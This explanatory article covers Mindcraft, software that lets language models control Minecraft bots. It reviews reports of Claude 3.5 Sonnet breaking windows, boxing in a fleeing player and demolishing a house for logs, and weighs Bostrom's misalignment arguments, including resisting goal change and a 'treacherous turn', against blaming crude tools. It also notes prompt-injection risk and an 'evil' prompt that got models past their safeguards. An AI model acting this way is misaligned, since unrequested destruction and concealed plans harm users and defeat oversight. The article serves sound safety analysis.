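# Mindcraft: language-model bots in Minecraft and the debate over their behavior

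## How Mindcraft lets a language model play Minecraft

Mindcraft is free, open-source software that lets a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, control a character, or bot, in the video game Minecraft. A player types a request into the game's chat, and the bot tries to carry it out. Videos and posts about these bots spread widely in 2024 and 2025, especially an account of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet following simple requests so single-mindedly that it damaged the game world. Some readers saw the account as a small preview of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what its users or developers intend. Others blamed crude tools and instructions. Both readings depend on how the software turns a player's request into the bot's actions.

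Minecraft is set in a world of cubic blocks. Players dig up blocks, make tools from them and build with them. In survival mode they also have to eat and fend off monsters. Several players can share one world, and the ordinary game does little to stop one of them from digging up another's house. A Mindcraft bot joins the world as another player. It is controlled by a language-model agent, a program that repeatedly sends a model a description of the situation, carries out the action in the model's reply, and reports the result back.

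### From hobby project to research platform

Mindcraft's documentation credits Kolby Nottingham and Max Robinson with creating the project. Nottingham had already published research on language models in Minecraft, and Robinson runs the YouTube channel Emergent Garden, where the project found its audience. A software directory's entry, *Mindcraft*, dates the open-source release to 16 August 2023, and the suggested citation in the repository's README still listed the project as a 2023 work by the two founders in November 2024. Public attention came in 2024. That February, Emergent Garden's *Playing Minecraft with ChatGPT* (2024) introduced "Andy", a ChatGPT-driven bot that gathered resources and fought monsters alongside Robinson on a private server. A tutorial for people who wanted to run their own bots followed in November.

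The best-known forerunner is Voyager, a research system that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues presented in 2023. In Voyager, a language model wrote small programs to control a Minecraft character and stored the ones that worked in a growing library of skills, while an automatic curriculum proposed what to try next. Voyager and Mindcraft both use Mineflayer, a JavaScript library that lets a program control a Minecraft character without a screen, mouse or keyboard. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) write in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* that a program can use Mineflayer to look up a character's position, health, inventory and surroundings, and to give it simple orders to go somewhere, dig up a block or attack. Mineflayer contains no knowledge of how to play, so Voyager's model supplied it by writing code. Mindcraft also lets the model write code, but adds a layer of ready-made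 actions on top, along with a chat interface for human players.

In April 2025, Nottingham and Robinson published a research paper on Mindcraft with researchers at the University of California, San Diego. In *Collaborating Action by Action*, White, Nottingham and colleagues (2025) spell the name MINDcraft and add MineCollab, a benchmark of cooking, crafting and construction tasks for teams of bots. (A 2021 research dataset called MindCraft, on dialogue between human players, is unrelated.) They note that until recently the platform had been used for casual play, and that they tested a frozen version, which may differ from the current software. A later version appeared at the NeurIPS 2025 conference as *Blocks, Bots, and Bottlenecks*.

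A copy of the Mindcraft README from January 2026 lists an official development team of eight and support for 18 model providers or local model runners, up from ten in November 2024. Researchers also use Mindcraft. *Gated Coordination for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration in Minecraft Game* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and Lee, Sidhu and colleagues (2026) use its agent set-up in *MineCEraft* to test models on construction engineering.

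### One request, step by step

Suppose a player named randy asks a bot for four oak logs. Mineflayer receives the chat line from the game server, just as any player's copy of the game would, and passes it to Mindcraft. The language model has no standing connection to the game, so Mindcraft must now assemble a prompt containing all the information the model will get about the situation.

Much of the prompt comes from the bot's profile, a settings file that names the models to use and contains the bot's standing instructions. Mindcraft adds a summary of earlier events, the bot's current status and inventory, a manual of the available commands, and a few worked examples of good replies. It picks the examples by their similarity to the current conversation. To measure similarity, it compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of a text's meaning, or counts overlapping words if the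 chosen provider offers no embeddings. The prompt ends with the recent conversation, the last message of which is randy's request.

The resulting message is long. Lemonade Server is a program for running language models on one's own computer, and its guide to using it with the bots, *Mindcraft*, reproduces a complete request. The request is 2,036 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, though the model only has to say hello and give its name. The extra text does seem to help. When White and colleagues removed either the memory summary or the examples, a Llama 70B model's success rate on their crafting tasks fell from 36% to 12%.

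The model replies with a line of text, which can mix ordinary chat with a command that begins with an exclamation mark. In the paper's example, to give randy four oak logs, the model only needs to output `!givePlayer("randy", "oak log", 4)`. Without that command, it would have to write Mineflayer code to find the nearest player named randy, travel there, identify the oak logs in the bot's inventory, and drop four of them for randy to pick up. Mindcraft recognizes the command and runs the corresponding code. The manual in the logged request allows one command per reply, and the software ignores anything after the command.

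The software then sends the outcome back to the model as text. In one log from the paper, it reports that the bot reached its partner and discarded one gold nugget, and that the partner received it. The software also reports failures, for instance by listing the ingredients that a recipe still needs. The model can then try again, issue a different command, just talk, or ignore the feedback. In another log, the software reports that a gift of oak planks never arrived, and the model moves straight on to handing over books.

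### What the commands cover

White and colleagues count 47 commands in Mindcraft's library. They put what they call "exceptional effort" into the library so that a test of collaboration would not depend on whether a model can handle Mineflayer's syntax and bugs.

| Purpose | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Look something up | `!inventory`, `!nearbyBlocks`, `!craftable`, `!entities` |
| Move around | `!goToPlayer`, `!followPlayer`, `!searchForBlock` |
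| Gather and make things | `!collectBlocks`, `!craftRecipe`, `!smeltItem` |
| Handle items | `!givePlayer`, `!putInChest`, `!takeFromChest` |
| Fight | `!attack`, `!attackPlayer` |
| Control the bot itself | `!stop`, `!setMode`, `!goal`, `!newAction` |
| Talk to other bots | `!startConversation`, `!endConversation` |
| Follow a building plan | `!getBlueprint`, `!checkBlueprint` |

These commands are convenient but imprecise. `!collectBlocks` takes a block type and a number, and fetches the nearest blocks of that type. It has no argument for where the blocks should come from or what they are part of, and an oak log in somebody's wall is the same type of block as one in a tree. `!attack` similarly targets the nearest creature of a given type. A model can avoid damaging the wall only if it identifies the problem beforehand and uses other commands or writes its own code.

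A bot has a harder time noticing its surroundings than a human player would. According to White and colleagues, it has to query for most observations, a design meant to keep the prompt short and uncluttered. The logged request automatically includes the bot's coordinates, health and hunger, the weather, the names of nearby players, and the blocks directly under, at and above the bot, but it doesn't describe the landscape. The `!nearbyBlocks` command lists only the types of block nearby, so a bot would struggle to recognize a house from it.

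The model does not normally receive pictures. Emergent Garden's *Vision and Vibe Coding* (2025) presented new commands for looking at a player or a position, which send a screenshot to a model that can interpret images. White and colleagues also tried visual input and found that it made no dramatic difference in initial tests, though they stress that they did not evaluate it rigorously.

### Generated code

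Some requests don't fit any specific command. For example, `!placeHere` places a single block and, according to its description, should not be used to build structures. For a house or a complicated tunnel, the model can call `!newAction` with a plan in plain English. Mindcraft then uses a different prompt to ask the same model, or a separate one the user has chosen for coding, to write JavaScript. It runs the code and returns the output, and the model can write a corrected version if something major went wrong. This is the part of Mindcraft most similar to Voyager, and most of the elaborate buildings depend on it.

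The developers disable code writing by default, and a user has to change the `allow_insecure_coding` setting to enable it. According to the README, the feature lets a language model write and execute code on the user's computer, and the sandbox (a restricted environment meant to contain this code) remains vulnerable to injection attacks. On a public server, anyone can type into the chat, which goes into the prompt, so a stranger might get the model to write malicious code. The developers tell users not to connect a bot to public servers with coding enabled. They also recommend running the program inside a Docker container for further isolation, but add that even this does not guarantee complete safety.

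The warning is about the user's computer. Switching off coding doesn't protect the Minecraft world, where a bot can still dig, take things from chests and attack.

### Actions the model does not choose

Mindcraft also runs automatic behaviors, called "modes", which constantly check the bot's surroundings and respond without a call to the language model. The logged request lists ten, all switched on. Among other things, they make the bot defend itself, run from danger, hunt animals, pick up items, place torches, free itself when stuck and keep some distance from others. Another, "cheat", helps with building, and White and colleagues disable it by default in their construction tasks. The model can turn a mode on or off with `!setMode`. A bot that kills a cow may therefore be following a request or running its hunting mode, and video footage alone often won't show which.

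An ordinary request ends once the model stops issuing commands. With `!goal`, the model or a player sets a written goal for the bot to work toward "endlessly", and Mindcraft keeps prompting the model with it without further input from anyone. The version of the software in Lemonade Server's log includes `!endGoal`, which the model should call when it has accomplished the goal. White and colleagues' list of 47 commands doesn't include an equivalent. Their benchmark software checks every round whether the task is complete and removes the bots from the world once it is. In open-ended play, someone or something has to decide when to stop. According to the command list, `!stop` halts only the actions and commands under way, while `!stfu` ends the self-prompting but lets the current action continue.

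Bots can also prompt each other. The command `!startConversation` starts a conversation between two bots, and a conversation manager marks each message as coming from another bot. A bot can hold only one conversation at a time, so bots in larger groups have to switch partners. Since models write much faster than Minecraft characters walk, the manager slows the conversation while one bot is busy and pauses it while both are. Each bot runs as a separate process, and its only information about its partners' work is what they send it or what it looks up.

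### The standing instructions

The prompt in White and colleagues' paper introduces the model as "a task-focused Minecraft bot" and fills in its current task. It repeats the instruction to focus on that task twice, the second time with the word "efficiently". The model should be human-like and brief, and should not apologize constantly, refuse requests, or pretend to act. For example, it should not just reply "Sure, I've stopped" but include the `!stop` command as well, presumably because models tended to announce actions they had not taken. The separate prompt for generated code also includes an instruction to be "maximally efficient and task-focused".

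The default prompt in the repository, as Lemonade Server logged it, describes the model as "a playful Minecraft bot" that should behave like a typical player "rather than an AI", and ends with an instruction to take a deep breath and have fun. It lacks the benchmark prompt's repeated calls for focus and efficiency, which therefore appear to have been added for the benchmark. We can't assume that every bot that went too far in a video had been given those calls. Both prompts include the rule against refusing requests and the instruction to use commands immediately.

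Neither prompt includes an instruction to respect other players' buildings or to check before doing something destructive. The description of the `!attackPlayer` command includes the line "Remember this is just a game and does not cause real life harm," probably because a model trained to avoid violence might otherwise refuse to use it. Users can rewrite the main prompt in the bot's profile, and the goal text is added to it, so anyone judging a particular incident would want the profile and the full log of that session.

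## What the bots were reported to do, and how well it is documented

The best-known story about a Mindcraft bot comes from janus, a pseudonymous researcher who posts on X as @repligate. Janus and some other players added two of Anthropic's models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, to a Minecraft server, and janus described the results in about 400 words. A forum user, Micael, reposted the text in *AI trying to play Minecraft*. Janus begins by comparing Sonnet's behavior to the catastrophic misalignment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has written about, but most of the account describes how Sonnet responded to everyday requests.

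### Gold and windows

When the players told Sonnet they needed gold, it would reply with something like "Understood, now focusing on objective to maximize gold acquisition" and go off to dig. Janus found it extremely effective. Sonnet wrote self-critical notes in a "diary", probably the running memory that Mindcraft includes in the prompt, and changed its approach when something didn't work. The players almost never saw it at work, but they did see the holes it left in the landscape, and janus often fell into them.

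Human players leave holes too when they mine, and janus doesn't say how many there were or how close they were to the house. The story is striking largely because of the word "maximize", since the players had only asked for some gold. But janus introduces the reply with "it would be like", which suggests janus was giving an impression of how Sonnet talked rather than quoting the chat. We don't know how the players made the request. If they used `!goal`, the software's repeated prompting would explain some of Sonnet's persistence.

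The players also had a house, and Sonnet sometimes brought things back to a chest inside. According to janus, Sonnet smashed the windows every time it went in or out, and never used the door or made a hole in a wall. The players could tell from the broken windows that it had been there. Janus guesses that going through the glass was "the least-action path", meaning the one that took the least effort.

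This is probably the most solid observation in the account, because it happened repeatedly and left damage that anyone in the house could see. It is less clear whether Sonnet or the software chose the windows. A model can order a Mindcraft bot to go somewhere and leave the route to the software, so Sonnet may never have considered the door. Janus also doesn't mention anyone asking Sonnet to stop breaking the glass, and the behavior would be much more worrying if it had continued after players complained.

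### Protecting the players

After the players asked Sonnet to protect them, janus writes, it "got really scary". Sonnet teleported from player to player every few seconds, scanned the area around each of them and killed any threat within seconds, so monsters were never a danger to janus.

Up to this point the players were getting what they had asked for, but janus was disturbed by how the bot did it. Some of that behavior came from the set-up. Minecraft characters can't ordinarily teleport in survival mode, so whoever ran the server had presumably allowed the bot to use console commands, which can move characters and place blocks directly. Some of the killing after the bot arrived may also have come from Mindcraft's self-defense mode. A round of visits every few seconds sounds more like a program loop than a new decision by a model each time.

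Then someone told Sonnet to protect janus specifically. Sonnet said "Understood" and wrote a routine that teleported Sonnet to janus and scanned for threats as before, but also placed blocks around janus as a protective barrier. Janus at first thought this was an attack. When janus tried to run away, the code adapted to janus's new location and kept placing blocks there.

In this incident, more than in any other, the bot worked directly against what a player was visibly trying to do. But a routine that looks up a player's position before placing each block will follow that player automatically, so the pursuit doesn't show that Sonnet noticed janus fleeing and carried on anyway. Sonnet may have written the code once and had no information about the chase until the code finished. The code and the log would show whether this happened. Janus doesn't mention whether the barrier ever closed or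 whether anyone told Sonnet to stop.

The barrier must have come after the players switched on generated code. Janus found Sonnet "terrifying" even before that, but doesn't say whether each of the other incidents came before or after.

Janus was also struck by how Sonnet addressed the output of its code as if it were a living being, with remarks like "Thanks for the stats". Janus had noticed the same habit in a separate incident, when Sonnet left the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's computer unusable. To janus, Sonnet seemed not to distinguish between the animate and inanimate parts of its surroundings, and to be "innocently and single-mindedly" carrying out its objectives. A more ordinary explanation for the remark is that Mindcraft returns the results of commands as text in the same conversation as the players' chat, and a model trained to be a polite assistant will often reply to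 a message with thanks, whether it came from a person or a program.

### The contrast with Opus

On the same server, Opus was "a harmless goofball". It often did nothing in the game because it was busy role-playing in chat.

Both models used the same software, so it is hard to blame the software alone for Sonnet's behavior. But a bot that spends its time chatting digs few holes, so Opus may have been harmless only because it did so little. Testing whether Opus was more considerate would require watching it fetch gold or guard a player for as long as Sonnet did, and janus reports no such comparison.

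The two bots may also have had different profiles. Emergent Garden (2024), in *How to Play Minecraft with AI*, treats a profile as specifying the bot's personality as well as its capabilities, and janus's text doesn't include either bot's profile. If the players had written a playful profile for Opus and a businesslike one for Sonnet, some of the difference between the bots would come from what the players wrote.

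### The evidence behind janus's account

Janus was there, which makes the account much more credible. It also includes details that don't fit a simple horror story, such as Sonnet's complete success in keeping monsters away. But it is the memory of one player, who found the experience frightening and described it that way.

Micael's repost contains only text, so it doesn't show whether janus attached screenshots or video to the original post on X. It includes no chat logs, prompts or generated code, and it is undated. The next message in the forum thread quotes Anthropic's October 2024 announcement that Claude could operate a computer, which suggests that janus wrote the post around that time, though it could be somewhat older.

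The date matters because Anthropic released two models under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the original in June 2024 and an upgraded one that October. Janus writes only "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". The post links to the Mindcraft repository, which identifies the software, but there is no record of which version the players ran or how they configured it. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the model, the profile and the wording of most of the requests.

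### The treehouse

The second well-known story appeared in October 2024, the week Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet. The newsletter writer thezvi reported in *AI #87* that Sonnet had been trying to build a treehouse on a Minecraft server and had torn down someone's house for the materials. It had used the command `collectBlocks("jungle_logs",15)`, which doesn't distinguish logs in a tree from logs in a house. The owner eventually noticed and told Sonnet to stop.

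This report is second-hand, and thezvi tells it in a couple of sentences without naming Mindcraft. Mindcraft is very likely the software involved, because the command has the same name and the same two arguments as Mindcraft's `!collectBlocks`. The quotation may not be exact, since Minecraft's name for the block is `jungle_log`.

Even so, the quoted command makes this case easier to understand than any of janus's. As quoted, a single call removes at most 15 blocks, enough to ruin a wall but not necessarily a whole house. Either the house was small, Sonnet called the command more than once, or "tears down" is a slight exaggeration.

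The treehouse story is also the only one of these incidents that includes a player's objection and its result. The damage ended when the owner intervened, but Thezvi doesn't specify whether the owner asked in chat or typed `!stop`, which doesn't depend on the model's agreement. Human players can use the same text commands as the bot, as Emergent Garden demonstrated in the first Mindcraft video. The story therefore doesn't establish that Sonnet was unaware of whose logs it was taking and stopped once it found out.

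We also don't learn who wanted the treehouse, or whether that person and the owner of the house were playing together. Thezvi refers to the model only as "Claude Sonnet", so it could be either version. In at least one later retelling online, a player asks for wood and the bot chops down that player's own treehouse, whereas in the earlier account Sonnet was trying to build the treehouse. In a response that thezvi relays, the philosopher Seth Lazar was already discussing what safeguard an agent would need in such a situation.

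### The videos

The videos have an advantage over the written accounts because anyone can watch what the bot does, but most of them show bots doing what somebody asked, well or badly.

Emergent Garden's description of the February 2024 video calls Andy "kind of an idiot, but occasionally smart", and one chapter is titled "Andy is an idiot". Andy had to carry out requests from chat and stay alive. Viewers' comments describe some of its failures. Andy announced that it was attacking a creeper, a monster that explodes, too late for the warning to help. It crashed, rejoined the game and apologized. It also dug a hole where a viewer expected it to place a bed. Emergent Garden asks people to watch the chapter on "dangerous code" before running the software themselves. Eight months before the treehouse story, then, the bot's main problem was incompetence, and many viewers found it endearing.

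Adonis Singh posted a clip of a Claude-built mansion on X on 27 October 2024, the same month as the treehouse story. He wrote that he had used "3.6 sonnet", an informal name for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had "told it to create a massive mansion step by step". He added that his PC had nearly crashed. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude was given access to Minecraft and it built a mansion*, the result had domes, arches, lighting and a detailed interior, although some people criticized its looks. Singh's post is better documented than janus's because it has a date, a specific model, a summary of the request and a video of the result. But it is evidence only of building skill. Claude built the massive mansion Singh requested, and Tom's Guide reports no damage to anything else in the world.

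*Good and Evil AI in Minecraft* (Emergent Garden, 2025), released in February 2025, is the video most directly relevant to misalignment. In it, Claude 3.5, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek designed and built large structures by writing JavaScript and console commands. The models produced impressive cathedrals. They also had to build livable houses and villages, which tested whether they understood what a Minecraft player needs from a building.

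Two further experiments give the video its title. Both involved villagers, the computer-controlled characters who live in Minecraft's villages. In the "good" experiment, Emergent Garden told the models to maximize benefit to the villagers by expanding and improving a small starter village and adding villagers to it. In the "evil" one, the models had to maximize the villagers' suffering, and they found inventive ways to do it. The video presents this as a sign of how quickly a prompt can get around a model's safeguards.

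That may be a fair worry about misuse, which is a different problem from the one janus described. The models destroyed villagers because a person told them to. The gold story was striking because Sonnet apparently supplied the word "maximize" itself, but here the word was in the instructions. It is also unclear how much of a safeguard the prompt bypassed, since human players torment villagers for fun and a model may reasonably treat the request as part of a game. Emergent Garden's own conclusion is mostly about people. The narrator groups AI with earlier powerful technologies whose effects depend on how humans use them.

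A less dramatic part of the same video is closer to the broken windows. Besides impressive buildings, the models, especially Claude, produced huge amounts of low-quality "slop" that gradually ruined their earlier work. Presumably nobody had asked for that. The models had been asked to build and kept building. This is the best filmed example of a side effect in the series, although the models ruined their own work and not another player's home.

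Later videos moved toward testing. In April 2025, Emergent Garden asked Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek to build things like pixel art and creeper statues, look at the results through the new vision commands, and correct their mistakes. The models' spatial reasoning remained limited even with pictures. (Altera's Project Sid, which people often mention alongside these videos, was a different system, from a team whose leader, Robert Yang, discussed its agents' modular control architecture with Mitchell (2025), in *‘Digital humans’ in a virtual world*.)

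The YouTube videos and the posts on X are a selection, because a bot that fetches some wood and then stands around, or that simply walks through a door, makes poor entertainment. Neither janus nor thezvi gives a number of sessions or requests, so readers can't work out from these stories how often a bot did damage.

The footage is incomplete, and it is also hard to tell a model's choices from automatic behaviors. In *Mindcraft Research Paper!*, Emergent Garden (2025) used a simple game modification that displays each bot's chat messages in a speech bubble over its head. Viewers can compare what a bot says with what it does, but they can't see the prompt it was answering.

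## Do the incidents show dangerous goal pursuit, or crude tools and instructions?

The original prompts and logs are missing, so people who agree on what the bots did can still disagree about why. Some may conclude that Claude 3.5 Sonnet pursued its goals in a dangerous way, and that a more capable system with the same tendency could do serious harm outside a game. Others may conclude that the damage occurred because Mindcraft gave an ordinary model crude commands, forceful instructions and little information about its surroundings.

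### Bostrom's argument

Janus took the first reading from Nick Bostrom. Bostrom's best-known example, from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), is an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence is an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. This one turns the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom suggests that a well-meaning team of programmers could cause the disaster with one big mistake in designing the system's goals.

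Bostrom later gave the reasoning in more detail in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The paper starts with the "orthogonality thesis", that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, so a brilliant planner could care only about calculating the decimals of pi. Bostrom then argues that a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal, and calls this the "instrumental convergence thesis". An agent will usually be better able to achieve its goal if it survives, keeps that goal unchanged, becomes smarter, improves its technology and acquires resources. The pi-calculating agent therefore has a reason to take resources that people need and to remove anyone who might interfere, and its goal gives it no reason not to.

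Giving an agent a smaller goal doesn't necessarily limit what it does. Bostrom considers an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it still can't be completely certain that there are 32 and that they all meet the specifications. One check might raise its confidence from, say, 99.9% to 99.99%, and each further check would raise it by less. But if checking doesn't require giving up anything the agent cares about, and it has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring resources to check with.

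Bostrom's argument is mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence. He writes that agents without easy ways to gather and use resources may often find that gathering more isn't worth the effort. So the argument doesn't predict that a 2024 chatbot in a video game would try to take over the server, and it wouldn't be refuted if no such chatbot ever did.

### The case for dangerous goal pursuit

The treehouse fits the core of Bostrom's argument well. Building a treehouse is a harmless goal, but it requires logs, and the house's value to its owner was not part of the goal. In telling the story, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) described the house as "composed of (virtual) atoms that could be used for something else". This alludes to AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known line that an AI need not hate you to have another use for your atoms.

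The protective barrier is arguably an even better example, because it harmed the person the bot was supposed to help. In the post that Micael copied, janus writes that with the monsters gone, "the only threat left to me was Sonnet itself". Janus also wanted to be able to walk around, which was too obvious to mention in the request. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a similar case, in which an AI with the goal of pleasing its sponsor might turn the sponsor into "a grinning idiot". The AI does whatever achieves its goal most fully, even if the sponsor wouldn't want it.

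Sonnet's competence also matters, because in Bostrom's argument an incomplete goal becomes dangerous when the agent is good at achieving it. An incompetent bot like the early Andy can't do much damage. Janus writes that Sonnet had "no chill" and was "locked in" as soon as it had a goal. The contrast with Claude 3 Opus suggests that the model made some difference. Janus also compared Sonnet's manner to the incident with Buck Shlegeris's computer, which didn't involve Minecraft commands.

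Janus's argument doesn't require Sonnet to have wanted to hurt anyone, and janus calls its single-mindedness innocent. Saying that the bot meant well therefore doesn't rebut the argument.

The reports support only part of Bostrom's argument. They describe damage to things the request didn't mention, but not an agent gathering resources for its own later use, protecting itself from being shut down, or trying to keep its goal from changing. Players had asked for the gold, so digging for it wasn't an intermediate aim that Sonnet came up with. In the treehouse story, the command was for 15 logs, and there is no sign that Sonnet sought extra logs to be sure of meeting the goal. The word "catastrophic" in janus's comparison depends on the parts of the argument that the incidents don't illustrate.

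### The case for crude tools and instructions

The other reading starts with how crude the `!collectBlocks` command is. A ten-line script with no language model could call it beside a jungle-wood house and take the same logs. If so, Sonnet's goals aren't needed to explain the damage.

This way of gathering is normal for Minecraft bots. The introductory example for *mineflayer-collectblock*, a plugin for collecting blocks, searches for a grass block within 64 blocks without checking whether it belongs to anyone. Minecraft doesn't ordinarily record who placed a block, so a programmer who wants a bot to respect other people's buildings has to add that information.

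thezvi in fact blames the command too, in the same passage as the line about atoms. The item appears in the newsletter's section on ways language models fail to be useful, with the joke "That's not a tree, that's my house" in the table of contents. The same issue has a separate section on the difficulty of aligning AI, and thezvi didn't put the treehouse there.

Mindcraft's standing instructions also pushed the bots to act and included no rule about other players' property. Automatic behaviors may have done some of the fighting. A model that did exactly what this setup encouraged could look single-minded to someone who saw only the holes it dug.

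Other evidence from October 2024 makes Sonnet look less relentless. In the computer-use announcement that Micael also copied into the forum thread, Anthropic describes two mishaps from recording its demonstrations. In one, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost all the footage. This did real damage, but a wrong click explains it without Bostrom's arguments about goals. In the other, Claude broke off from a coding demonstration to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park, which is the opposite of pursuing a goal single-mindedly. Janus may have used the earlier Sonnet, and two anecdotes prove little, but they are about as detailed as the Minecraft stories.

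Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* also offers some support for caution. It begins by warning against anthropomorphism, giving the example of someone who remarks that a vending machine is taking a long time to think about their hot chocolate. Bostrom says people make this mistake about machines' motivations as well as their abilities. Janus often describes the models by temperament, calling Opus a goofball and saying Sonnet has no chill. Those descriptions may prove useful as summaries of the models' behavior, but they can also lead a reader to credit the model with something the software did.

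Crude tools are only a partial excuse, though. A human player who had only `!collectBlocks` would probably look around first and walk away from any house before using it. The tool explains how a careless choice could destroy a house, but not why the model made that choice. Sonnet's defenders can reply that a human player sees the house on the screen, while Sonnet would have had to infer it from a list of block types.

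The tools did not have to be this crude either. The release notes for Talos, another developer's AI companion for Minecraft, list a fix for a bug that stopped it from correctly remembering blocks placed by the player and avoiding their destruction (Metropolize, *v0.3.1-beta (2025-10-05)*, 2025). Talos also tries to clean up the dirt and cobblestone it places to reach the tops of trees. At least one developer has therefore treated respect for the player's buildings as an ordinary software feature that can have bugs. If such a feature would have saved the house, that supports blaming the tools.

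### Testing the readings on the broken windows

Janus's broken windows are the easiest incident to check, because documentation exists for the way Minecraft bots choose a route. Mineflayer bots commonly use a plugin, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, to get around. It relies on A*, a standard search method that assigns a cost to each possible step and looks for the route with the lowest total. A copy of the plugin's documentation from May 2024, some months before janus's account was circulating, lists these default settings:

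| Setting | Default |
| --- | --- |
| Break blocks that are in the way | On |
| Extra cost of breaking a block | 1 |
| Open doors | Off |
| Blocks the bot may never break | Chests and unbreakable blocks |

The door setting is named `canOpenDoors`, but its description mentions only fence gates and calls the feature "unreliable and known to be buggy". Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects and their open issues, lists a proposal from more than a year before November 2024 to change the setting's default to "false". Presumably the developers had once left it on by default and later reconsidered.

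With these defaults, the bot can't enter through a closed door, but it can dig through the side of the house, which carries only a small penalty. If Sonnet told the bot to go to the chest, the plugin may well have routed it through the building. Janus guessed that the windows were the "least-action path". That may have been almost literally true, but the plugin would have calculated the path, and Sonnet would have learned only that the bot had arrived. The bot would also have left the chest intact while breaking the parts of the house in its way.

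This explanation is an inference. It assumes that the players' copy of Mindcraft used the plugin with these settings unchanged, and that Sonnet relied on the plugin instead of writing its own code for moving around. It also explains only half of what janus saw. A flat penalty for breaking any block gives the bot no reason to prefer glass to a wall, and janus says that Sonnet never went through the walls. Perhaps the windows happened to be on the routes to the chest that the plugin ranked best, but janus doesn't describe the layout of the house.

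Still, Sonnet is much more likely to have avoided the door because of a buggy setting than because of anything it wanted. A bug would also make the repetition less disturbing. Janus writes that Sonnet changed its strategy when it noticed something didn't work, but if the software reported a successful trip each time, Sonnet would not have noticed a problem and might have kept breaking the windows.

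The players could have prevented the damage. *Mineflayer-pathfinder* lets a programmer turn off digging or add a penalty for breaking blocks in a chosen area, and a penalty of 100 prevents it entirely. Protecting one house would take a few lines of code, but someone would have to anticipate the problem before the bot arrived.

### Where the two readings disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whether Sonnet knew what it was damaging. It might have had no information that the logs were part of a house, it might have ignored clues or failed to look for any, or it might have recognized the house and taken the logs anyway. Only the last possibility is close to the AI in *Superintelligence*, which could understand its sponsor's wishes and still act against them. A transcript in which Sonnet mentioned somebody's house and then called `!collectBlocks` would be strong evidence of dangerous goal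 pursuit, but nobody has produced one.

If Sonnet had clues and ignored them, both readings are partly right. We would still blame a builder who demolished the wrong house because they hadn't checked the address. Sonnet could presumably have said, if asked, that people object to losing their houses. Its failure would be not applying that knowledge to a routine request for wood. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could ask a superintelligence to work out the intention behind a request instead of spelling everything out themselves. A language model can already do some of that, but only if it considers the intention before acting.

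Another disagreement is about what would happen if someone told the bot to stop. Bostrom's paperclip maker would resist "with all its might" any attempt to change its goal, whereas in the treehouse story the damage ended after the owner intervened. However, Bostrom also argues that an AI too weak to win might hide its plans until nobody could resist it, and calls the moment when it stops hiding them a "treacherous turn". On that view, a bot that obeys while it is weak hasn't shown that it is safe. The argument is logically sound, but it adds little evidence of dangerous goal pursuit in the Minecraft case. If continuing to dig would support that reading, then stopping must count against it at least a little, and there is no sign that Sonnet was concealing anything, since it left holes all over the landscape.

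A more useful test would be to see how the bot handles later requests after it stops. Suppose the owner explains that the logs were part of a house, and the next day someone asks for more wood near another house. If the bot checks before taking logs from the second house, it has learned something about what people care about, and not just to leave the first house alone. In Mindcraft, the result would depend partly on whether the bot's memory summary included the explanation, so even this test wouldn't isolate the model completely.

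Comparing models is the most direct way to find out how much of the behavior came from Sonnet. Janus's comparison with Opus is suggestive, but Opus did too little to be a fair control. A better test would give several models the same profile, world and tasks, then count the blocks each one broke without being asked. It should also include a scripted bot that calls the obvious command for each task. If the script breaks as many windows as Sonnet does, that would point to the software. The case for dangerous goal pursuit would be much stronger if the other models walked around the house and Sonnet broke through it.

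The owner may not care why the house is gone. The model, the prompt and the library of commands together did something nobody intended, and in that sense the treehouse incident was a case of misalignment whatever the cause. A blunt command is also a fairly literal example of a goal that leaves out what people care about, so the second reading doesn't refute Bostrom as thoroughly as it might appear to.

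The cause matters for preventing further incidents. If the problem is the command, a developer can add a check for nearby buildings and expect most of the damage to end. But if the model will pursue its goal by any means left to it, it may respond to a blocked command by writing code that does the same thing. The cause also affects what to expect from more capable models. They should do less damage if the problem is that current models don't recognize a house, but they could do more if current models recognize it and take the wood anyway.

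### Lazar's proposal

According to thezvi, the philosopher Seth Lazar responded to the treehouse story by suggesting that, when it matters, we should require either verifiers or agents that can recognize "morally relevant features" of new choice situations. His suggestion would apply on either reading of the incidents. A verifier would be a separate check on an action before the bot carries it out. In the treehouse case, it might inspect the 15 logs the command was about to collect, detect planks and a door attached to them, and make the bot ask first. Alternatively, the bot could be good enough at noticing such things not to need a verifier.

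Lazar's proposal goes further than a list of protected blocks. A rule against breaking anything a player has placed would save the house, but it would also stop a bot from clearing away its own scaffolding or helping a friend renovate. It would not have helped janus either, because the barrier harmed janus by adding blocks. The barrier was bad because janus was trying to leave, and a programmer is unlikely to have written a rule about that beforehand. Handling new situations is therefore both the important part of the proposal and the difficult one.

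thezvi replied that something like this does seem necessary, but that it ultimately "just raises further questions", without listing them. Some are easy to supply. A verifier that receives only the coordinates and block types the bot already had will be nearly as blind as the bot. Someone has to decide what counts as morally relevant on a server where raiding your neighbors may be part of the fun, and whether an abandoned house counts as a house. The condition "when it matters" is also difficult to apply, because a request for 15 jungle logs looked like one of the many times when it didn't. To know that this call needed checking, the system would already have had to notice the house.

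## What measured tests of Minecraft agents found

On the web forum LessWrong, Yonatan Cale suggested using Minecraft to test whether an AI system notices things like the house. Cale liked the game because an AI can play it well without behaving well, whereas in chess it is hard to say what a capable but misaligned player would do. Cale used "aligned" to mean that the AI would take human values into account as a person intuitively would, in a situation unlike those in its training.

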